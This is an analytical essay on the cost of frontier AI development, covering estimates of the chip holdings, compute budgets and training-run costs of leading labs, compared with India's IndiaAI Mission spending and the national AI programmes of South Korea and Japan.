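Estimates for the other developers involve more guesswork. The evidence for Anthropic includes an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and what is known about one large Amazon campus in Indiana. For xAI, Epoch AI mostly counted the chips at xAI's two Memphis sites. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their frontier labs share them with other work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents compute to outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini model for companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads to show,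 and outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that this took about half of them.

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, with ranges that it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure:

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
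| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| xAI | 615 | 551–700 |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were still in boxes or half-built data centres. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If chips take six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. Whether the share is under half therefore depends on the delay, which nobody has measured for the whole industry. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks, which favours the lower share. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has received anything, which would make the delay longer than the installation time.

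The count also leaves out some work for the labs' customers. When a company uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the model on its own chips. Epoch AI thinks including such work would add about 25% to the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic. That would bring the five developers to about 6.9 million H100-equivalents, or 43% of the 16 million.

Frontier model companies brought in a little over 10% of the $214 billion in revenue that Microsoft's cloud business earned in the year to June 2026. Their share of Microsoft's chips is probably well above 10%, because the cloud revenue includes office software, which uses far less computing per dollar of revenue than AI does.

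The laboratories' share is also rising. OpenAI's computing capacity has been quadrupling each year, while the world's total has been tripling. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue that long undisturbed, since by then the laboratories could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

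### From $730 billion to research

Getting from capex to research takes three assumptions.

None of the companies reports how much of its capex is for AI, so the table below assumes 80%, with a range of 70% to 90%. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon's net spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in a year, which the company attributed mainly to AI. Its cash flow figures imply total spending of about $211 billion, so the increase alone was 45% of the total, and some of the earlier spending was for AI too. Alphabet describes the vast majority of its capex as infrastructure to support AI. AI spending is also hard to separate from other spending, because AI agents need ordinary processors and storage too.

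The 38% above is frontier developers' share of all the chips in service, but capex pays for new ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their capacity in 2026, the world's total triples and the other three developers keep their share of that total, the five would take about 47% of the added capacity. The table assumes 45%, with a range of 30% to 60%. It also assumes that the same proportion of the four hyperscalers' new chips goes to frontier developers. The true proportion could be higher, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the main suppliers of computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic, or lower, because xAI builds its own data centres and OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave.

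The last step is to estimate the share that goes to research rather than inference. OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025, according to an estimate from reported figures, and research had a larger share the year before. Anthropic put a larger share into research in the first half of 2026. Google may put more into inference because it has so many users. The table assumes that half goes to research, with a range of 40% to 65%.

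| 2026, in billions of dollars | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies (their guidance) | 720 | 730 | 740 |
| For AI (assumed 70%, 80%, 90%) | 504 | 584 | 666 |
| Used by the five frontier developers (assumed 30%, 45%, 60%) | 151 | 263 | 400 |
| Used for research (assumed 40%, 50%, 65%) | 60 | 131 | 260 |

In the central case, 18% of the spending pays for capacity that frontier developers use for research. The share is 8% in the low case and 35% in the high case, but all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either figure. Final training runs would use only a minority of that research capacity.

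The $131 billion is the purchase price of equipment that is used for several years. Spread over five years, as with the one-gigawatt data centre earlier, it comes to about $26 billion a year for all five developers together. Their actual research costs are higher, because they also use equipment from earlier years and because this figure excludes electricity and interest.

### What a state is up against

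Capex does show who can add capacity quickly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. Leicht put most national projects at 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. At Amazon's rate, installing 100,000 chips takes 16 days and installing 500,000 takes under three months. The comparison is loose because Amazon's chips vary in computing power, but a state that takes three years to build its project will not catch up with a hyperscaler on volume.

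Hyperscalers can also reserve supplies years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies. The laboratories reserve computing from the hyperscalers in the same way. Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year, however much computing it uses. A finance ministry that can promise money only one budget at a time is a less attractive customer, especially when demand still exceeds supply, as Hood said in October.

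This competition raises the price for everyone else. Epoch AI reported in May that the rental price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026. An increase from $2.00 to $2.60 an hour would raise the cost of the hypothetical training run of 10²⁶ operations from $225 million to about $290 million. That is a substantial increase, but $290 million is still 0.04% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

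Owning the most chips does not guarantee the best model. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Anthropic was using, yet Epoch AI described Meta in May as spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic had reached the frontier while owning very little hardware. A state could also rent chips, and its entry cost would then depend on how much computing a competitive laboratory needs, not on how much the chips' owners invest. If OpenAI still used half its computing for research at the end of 2025, that research alone occupied about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest of the typical national projects Leicht described.

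## What a training run and a year at the frontier cost

A state that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, pays for computing by the hour, so a few assumptions are enough to estimate the cost of a single final training run. The cost of a whole year at the frontier is harder to estimate from outside. For a long time the best estimates came from leaked documents, but since October Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, has been a better source.

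### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations

Denain and Wu's formula also works for a larger run than the earlier example of 10²⁶ operations. The H800's exact peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.35 \times 3600} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{8}\ \text{chip-hours.}$$

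At $2 an hour, 400 million chip-hours cost about $0.8 billion. The run would keep 100,000 chips busy for five and a half months.

The 35% is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. They set the range low because the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, has slower memory and slower links between chips. An American laboratory with H100s should do better, though a team running its first large cluster may not.

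| Utilisation | Chip-hours (millions) | Cost at $1.50 an hour ($bn) | Cost at $2 ($bn) | Cost at $3 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 562 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 35% | 401 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The most expensive combination costs nearly five times as much as the cheapest, and the state would get the same model for its money.

Some developers cut costs by training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for such training. If utilisation stays at 35%, the run needs about 262 million chip-hours and costs $0.5 billion.

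Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the cost because it uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations and runs at 10% utilisation, while everything else runs at 35%, chip time rises to about 600 million hours and the cost to $1.2 billion, nearly half of it for reinforcement learning. If it runs at 5%, the total cost is $1.8 billion. The one-fifth share is a guess. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much computing as training the underlying model.

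The price of a chip-hour depends on how the customer buys it. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from xAI, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the $15 billion a year Anthropic pays were all for that site, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of a second site, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. At $5.70, the example run would cost $2.3 billion. A government that wanted 100,000 chips next month would be in a similar bargaining position.

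The best evidence on the cost of a real model concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the cluster's size and the run's length rather than the number of operations, relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

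Epoch AI earlier estimated that the largest runs become 2.4 times as expensive each year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $390 million in 2024 to more than $2 billion in 2026. But the estimate covers models from before GPT-4.5, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still had little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore an illustration, not a measurement of any 2026 model. It is a little over twice the size of GPT-4.5's run, if that run also reached 35% utilisation.

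### The research behind the final run

A government could afford to spend $0.8 billion once on a training run, but the research behind such a run costs several times as much. The exact multiple is uncertain because it depends on the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total research spending when they went public in January 2026, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. Because a model comes out months after the company pays for its computing, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. They then estimated the number of operations used to train each model and converted it to dollars with the formula.

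Neither Chinese company publishes its utilisation or the price it pays per hour, so Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from assumed ranges. In each round they used the same utilisation and price for all the models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. A wrong guess therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction, which makes the error bars wider than if the errors cancelled out.

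| Company | Period of spending | Research compute ($m) | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |

Each row has a weakness. The $5 billion for OpenAI consists of $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. OpenAI booked only $1 billion for research because it was spreading the cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%. If it booked the whole cost at once, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. The documents also date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are forecasts.

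MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research that led to them in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its research figure covers only computing bought from other companies, not the machines it owns.

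The shares also measure spending rather than the number of operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of the money, but they would account for about 17% of the operations if its experiments reached half the utilisation of the final runs. A state pays for the wasted hours too, so the share of spending is the relevant one for its budget.

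Even with all these corrections, final runs remain a minority of the spending at each company. There is much less evidence on whether a follower can skip the experiments. MiniMax's research computing for a year cost 3% of what OpenAI spent in 2024, and Z.ai's cost 4%. Both companies were behind the frontier and had the leaders' published methods and finished models available, but they still spent most of their research money on something other than final runs. Their costs were low mainly because they did everything on a small scale, including the final runs.

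They may also have benefited from distilling another company's models, which would be awkward for a government. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, by collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. The evidence against Z.ai is very weak. One of its models often calls itself Claude, but it could have learned that from AI-written text on the web. If distillation did replace some of MiniMax's experiments, that part of the saving would be available only to a laboratory willing to copy from a company whose models its own government may be buying.

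### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported from the prospectus. The figure for the first half of 2025 was $2.33 billion. An amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year at that rate. These figures are much more reliable than the projections that leaked to journalists, but the interim statements are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

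The $40 billion rate probably overstates what the same computing would cost a customer who plans ahead. About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for computing under short-term commitments. The company said this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. If short-term computing costs 50% more, buying all the capacity under multi-year contracts would cost about $33 billion a year.

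The total for calendar year 2026 will also be below $40 billion, because the first half was much cheaper. If the fourth quarter costs the same as the third, the total will be about $29 billion.

If two-thirds of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to research, that was $6 billion in six months. The proportion was similar in 2025, when Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference, according to reports that Epoch AI relied on. At two-thirds, research computing would cost about $19 billion for all of 2026, or about $27 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The higher figure assumes that research got its usual share of the extra chips Anthropic rented over the summer, but those may have gone mostly to serving customers.

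Anthropic's capex for the first half of 2026 was $482 million because it rents its computing equipment. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) was surprised at how low the figure was. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how other parties pay for the equipment.

To get more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, Anthropic signed a five-year lease with a company set up for the purpose. Investors then committed to lend that company $34.5 billion to buy the machines, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which helps make the chips and profits when more go into use, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last.

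Under this arrangement, a company whose annualised revenue was under $9 billion when it announced its building plans got the use of equipment worth several times that amount. A government with sound credit could sign the same kind of lease, with its own promise to pay replacing Broadcom's. Taxpayers would cover the lease payments over five years, and the contract would bind later governments.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

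Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $895 billion. They differ mostly because the October prospectus left the total blank, so readers added up the contracts themselves and did not all count the same ones.

Tully counted seven contracts, for cloud services and leased equipment, and got $630 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, got roughly $800 billion from the same document. The amended filing then gave the missing total, $895.4 billion. Rijo explains that this covers all purchase commitments and leases, including those Anthropic signed after the end of September, and that substantially all of it is for computing and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. The $895.4 billion figure is therefore the most complete. The smaller figures are partial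 counts of the same commitments, so adding any two of the figures together would count contracts twice.

The three large cloud companies that have invested in Anthropic hold $269 billion of its compute contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Leases involving Broadcom account for another $161.2 billion.

Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion that Tully counted. At the third-quarter rate of spending, it would take eleven years to work through the non-cancellable part and more than twenty for the full $895.4 billion. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the cost of any one year.

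### OpenAI's $50 billion

OpenAI expects a larger bill for 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May in its court battle with Elon Musk. He said OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing this year, compared with about $30 million in 2017. The 2026 figure is a forecast, though Brockman gave it under oath and should know the company's plans.

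Sources differ on how much of the $50 billion is for research. If the even split that Epoch AI estimated for 2025 still applies, the figure is $25 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays reporting by The Information, gives a higher figure from OpenAI's internal plans in early 2026: $32 billion for model training that year, or 64% of Brockman's total.

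The company's results for 2025 also suggest a share above half. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If all the money paid to Microsoft bought computing, research took at least two-thirds of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud services. But OpenAI also reported a $7.5 billion cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for customers. Adding that to the Microsoft payments gives $18 billion, more than the whole reported cloud bill. Some of the $7.5 billion may be for things other than computing, or the reports may define cloud spending differently. A range of $25 billion to $32 billion for research in 2026 covers both readings.

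### Staff and everything else

Computing made up only a little over half of Anthropic's expenses in the first half of 2026. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its expenses were about $17 billion, of which $8 billion was for things other than computing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts operating expenses for the third quarter alone at $17.5 billion. Roughly $7.5 billion of that was for things other than computing, including $2 billion of accounting charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

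A state would not have to pay all of that. Much of it covers selling to companies, and part of it is pay in shares, which dilutes the stakes of Anthropic's owners but uses no cash. A public laboratory has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay cash instead or hire people who accept less pay.

The Chinese companies have small payrolls. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 15% of its expenses. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in six months, or 23% of its expenses. Anthropic spent about 30% of its 2025 total on staff and all other non-computing costs combined.

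A state that hired 1,000 researchers and engineers at an average of $1 million each would spend $1 billion a year on payroll. That is more than the $0.8 billion for the final run in the example, but it would add only 4% to a research computing bill of $25 billion. Recruiting 1,000 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them.

### The cost of building instead

Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre comes from a model of a typical site that an American hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems. The gigawatt is the power available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI also tracks real American sites, which typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Per gigawatt of the whole facility's power, including cooling and other overheads, the total cost is closer to $30 billion. A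 government that announces a one-gigawatt data centre may mean either kind of gigawatt, a difference of about $14 billion.

The loans behind Anthropic's sites give a rough check on the figure for real sites. Besides the $34.5 billion for chips, investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The chips draw a little over a gigawatt, so the loans for chips and buildings together come to somewhat less than $45 billion per gigawatt, in line with that figure. The match may be partly luck, because the loans may not cover the full cost of the buildings.

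Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one by calculating the equal yearly payments that would repay the cost of each asset, with interest, over its useful life. The yearly payment is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. Including running costs, the one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year.

Dividing $38 billion by five and adding running costs gives the same figure. Leaving out interest makes that estimate too low, but treating the building as worthless after five years makes it too high, and the two errors roughly cancel. The lifespan of the chips affects the annual cost far more than either error. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the chips last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

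Electricity adds much less to the cost than public debate about data centres suggests. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads. That comes to about 7 billion kilowatt-hours, or $0.6 billion, a year. In a country where industrial power costs twice as much, the site would cost $0.6 billion, or 7%, more a year. Where developers can build may still depend on whether and how soon they can get power.

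Renting the same capacity costs more than owning it. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, for an average of about 1.25 gigawatts if its capacity grew steadily through the year. That is nearly $13 billion per gigawatt, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate of what an owner pays. OpenAI's capacity figure may include overheads that Epoch AI's estimate leaves out, in which case the gap is wider.

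A state that built its own site might save a third compared with renting, but only if it kept its chips busy and they stayed useful for five years. If they became obsolete for frontier work after three, it would save nothing. A hyperscaler can move old chips to easier work for millions of other customers, but a state that had built a site for one laboratory would have fewer uses for them.

A one-gigawatt site is also far bigger than one final run requires. OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If that many chips could all work on the same run at 35% utilisation, they would finish 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days and be free for other research for the rest of the year.

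### Three price tags

The evidence supports these sums for comparison with state budgets. All of them are for rented computing and exclude staff.

| What the money pays for | Price tag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One final run | $1 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ operations cost $0.6–2.8 billion, or $1.1 billion at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour |
| One year of research compute | $20–30 billion | Anthropic about $19 billion for 2026, or $27 billion at its third-quarter rate; OpenAI $25–32 billion |
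| One year of all computing at a leading laboratory | $40–50 billion | Anthropic close to $40 billion at its third-quarter rate; OpenAI about $50 billion for 2026 |

The $1 billion estimate for a final run is the least certain of the three and may well be too low. If OpenAI still spends 9.6% of its research compute on final runs, as it did in 2024, those runs will cost $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion in 2026. That total covers several models, so a single run could still cost about $1 billion, but the largest could cost twice that. An error of this size would matter to a government that wanted to train only one model, but not much to one that wanted to run a laboratory, because the final run is a small part of a laboratory's yearly bill either way.

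The estimate for research compute rests on firmer evidence, but its range is wide because neither company has published a full-year split for 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 rent per gigawatt, $25 billion would pay for about two gigawatts for a year. Building that capacity would cost roughly $75 billion up front, or $17 billion a year over the life of the equipment.

The step from research to all computing pays mainly for inference, so it is the part that a state could most easily leave out.

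With a budget between $1 billion and $25 billion, a follower could make one serious attempt, relying on the leaders to show it what works. MiniMax put 22.6% of its research compute into final runs. At that share, a $1 billion final run would require about $4.4 billion of research compute in all. At Z.ai's share it would require $8 billion, and at OpenAI's 2024 share more than $10 billion. No company in the study has tried this at such a scale. The two followers trained models that cost tens of millions of dollars, and experiments that a small laboratory can skip may be necessary when the final run costs a billion.

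## What India, South Korea and Japan have committed

India has budgeted ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.1 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, its main public AI programme. That is about the cost of one final training run for a frontier model, and over a third of the money is for things other than computing and models. South Korea and Japan have announced much larger programmes, and each could pay for a final training run every year. None of the three has committed enough for one year of research compute at a leading laboratory, which costs $20–30 billion.

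The dollar figures for India assume ₹95.5 to the dollar, a rate derived from two reports on the same chip programme. *India pledges $20 billion to boost chips and smartphones* (Stan, 2026) values the programme at $13.3 billion, and *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (Business Today, 2026) values it at 1.27 trillion rupees. When the Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, a dollar cost about ₹83, so the budget was worth $1.25 billion. The rupee has since fallen, and the mission can now buy about 13% fewer dollar-priced chips.

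### What the IndiaAI Mission is for

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) lists the targets that the ministry in charge gave the committee. The ministry wants at least 10,000 GPUs for start-ups and researchers, 15 to 20 Indian models, money for 1,050 start-ups and support for 13,500 students. Some of the models should have more than 100 billion parameters and be trained on data in India's main languages, for use in fields such as healthcare, farming and government. The ministry also speaks of making India a global AI leader, but none of its targets involves matching the best American or Chinese models.

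*India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian policy think tank the Takshashila Institution, takes a similar view of the programme. It found that all 11 mentions of AI in the February 2026 budget speech concerned everyday uses such as farming, education and accessibility. Frontier prices therefore show how far India is from building frontier models, which has mostly not been its goal.

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a second report from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the official split of the budget.

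| Component | ₹ crore | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 478 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre (develops models) | 1,971 | 206 | 19% |
| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 203 | 19% |
| Courses, scholarships and teaching labs | 883 | 92 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 72 | 7% |
| Public datasets | 200 | 21 | 2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 11 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,372 | 1,086 | 100% |

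Only the computing and Innovation Centre components could fund training. Together they come to $684 million, or $137 million a year. That is an upper limit on the money available for training, because universities and start-ups also use the computing money for work unrelated to building a national model.

The Chinese developer MiniMax spent almost the same amount, $141 million, on research compute in a year. So India has budgeted enough for one company of MiniMax's size, and MiniMax is well behind the frontier. But India has chosen to support 20 model proposals, an average of less than $7 million a year each.

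### What India has actually spent

Spending has been far lower than the five-year total suggests.

| Financial year (April–March), ₹ crore | Ministry's request | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 (to 31 December) |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | – |

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through the mission, the ministry had spent ₹276 crore, or 2.7% of the total. If it spent all of the revised budget for 2025–26 and the budget for 2026–27, it would have used only 18% of the money after three of the five years. To spend the rest, it would need about ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the current budget.

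The ministry told the committee that it had spent the early period setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that work had recently sped up. The finance ministry cut the 2025–26 budget partly because so little had been spent in the first half of the year. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports that the committee was worried that the ministry could not get the sums it asked for. But the ministry had spent only a third of its revised budget in nine months, which weakens its case for more. So far, the mission has been limited more by its ability to spend money than by a shortage of it.

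Takshashila gives a much higher figure of more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies "disbursed" by February 2026. That is four times what the ministry's accounts show for the entire mission up to December. The ₹1,100 crore is most likely the amount officials had approved, and developers had yet to use most of it.

### The mission in days of Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $109 million a day.

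| India's money | $ million | Equivalent time at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole five-year mission | 1,086 | 10 days |
| One year of the mission, on average | 217 | 2 days |
| One year of computing and model money, on average | 137 | 30 hours |
| Whole budget for 2026–27 | 105 | 23 hours |
| Spent April–December 2025 | 27 | 6 hours |
| Spent in 2024–25 | 2 | 27 minutes |

India would need more than seven years to fund a $1 billion final training run at $137 million a year. A year of research compute at a leading laboratory costs 150 to 220 times that annual sum. The gap is wider under the 2026–27 budget, which provides $66 million for computing and models if they get their planned 63% share.

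India pays less than others for chip time. Companies in the mission's first three bidding rounds offered Nvidia H100s for around ₹140 ($1.47) an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At that price, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 25% utilisation would cost about $820 million, compared with $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. That is still six years of India's funding for computing and models, and nobody has offered India that many hours at ₹140.

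### Chips that the state does not own

India's best-known AI figure is its national GPU capacity, which had passed 38,000 by December 2025, nearly four times the target. The government announced another 20,000 GPUs in February 2026 (Menon, 2026, *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, for both figures).

Private companies, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, own these chips and bid to supply them at a fixed hourly price, and the state subsidises approved users. The average winning price is about ₹115 an hour. Users pay about ₹65, as Sahdev (2026) notes in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. This helps explain how India can exceed its chip target while spending so little, since the government pays nothing for idle chips.

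Many of the chips seem to be idle. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government now plans to encourage the companies to sell capacity worldwide at commercial rates. For the next 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of chip time in advance and hand it out as people apply.

That promise could cost about ₹5,000 crore, because running 10,000 chips for five years takes 438 million chip-hours, at ₹115 each. This is more than the mission's entire computing component, and a single year would use up the whole 2026–27 budget. If users took every hour and paid ₹65 for it, the cost to the state would drop to about ₹2,200 crore. The state would also pay for any unused hours, a risk that the companies carry today.

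The chips are also few by the standards of the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The first 18,693 chips come to about 5% of that number, though in March 2025 the government's press office, PIB, described them as about two-thirds of what ChatGPT runs on. The full 38,000 are a mixture of Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips spread over more than a dozen suppliers. Even if they were all H100s in one place, they would take 14 to 20 months to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

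ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the Indian government has ordered its own system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi. If that speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, the machine equals about 1,100 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, the model behind Malagon and colleagues' estimates, in about 100 days. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 41 years. India will therefore soon own enough computing power to train a useful model by late-2024 standards, if officials reserve the machine for one team.

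### The models India pays for

According to a minister's reply to parliament, reported by ANI, the 20 selected proposals are for 12 large multimodal models (which handle images or speech as well as text) and eight small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam AI, a start-up, has released language models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other developers have launched speech, video and multilingual models. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government announced another model family, Chariot-1, in November 2026.

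Sarvam's larger model meets the official target of 100 billion parameters, but the number of parameters says little about cost or ability. A generous estimate assumes that the model used all 105 billion parameters for every token and learned from as much text as DeepSeek-V3:

$$6 \times (1.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

That is about 2% of the 5 × 10²⁶ run, and at 25% utilisation it would take roughly 10 million H100-hours and cost $15 million at the Indian price. The state's support appears to be worth a sum of the same order. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government would receive shares in return for subsidised computing, in connection with a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

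Takshashila says over 85% of the computing subsidies went to Indian generative models. That would be about ₹935 crore, or $98 million. If India had spent all of it on H100 time at ₹140 an hour for a single training run, with no experiments, the run could have reached about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the frontier example. India instead divided the money among at least seven developers. This makes sense for a programme meant to produce speech tools, video generators and small models as well as a large one, but it rules out a serious attempt at the frontier, even within the existing budget.

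Private investors now give Sarvam more than the state does. It raised $345 million in 2026 (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*), over three times the whole mission's budget for 2026–27. The company has announced a service that runs other developers' open models, some of them Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think it is fair to ask whether a company with state-subsidised chips should offer such a service, but they mainly blame a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them.

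The government may try to create demand for Indian models by other means. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that it may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer them and avoid foreign frontier systems. Such a rule would protect those sectors from a cut-off like the one in June 2026, but it would also resemble the forced use of a national champion that Leicht warned about.

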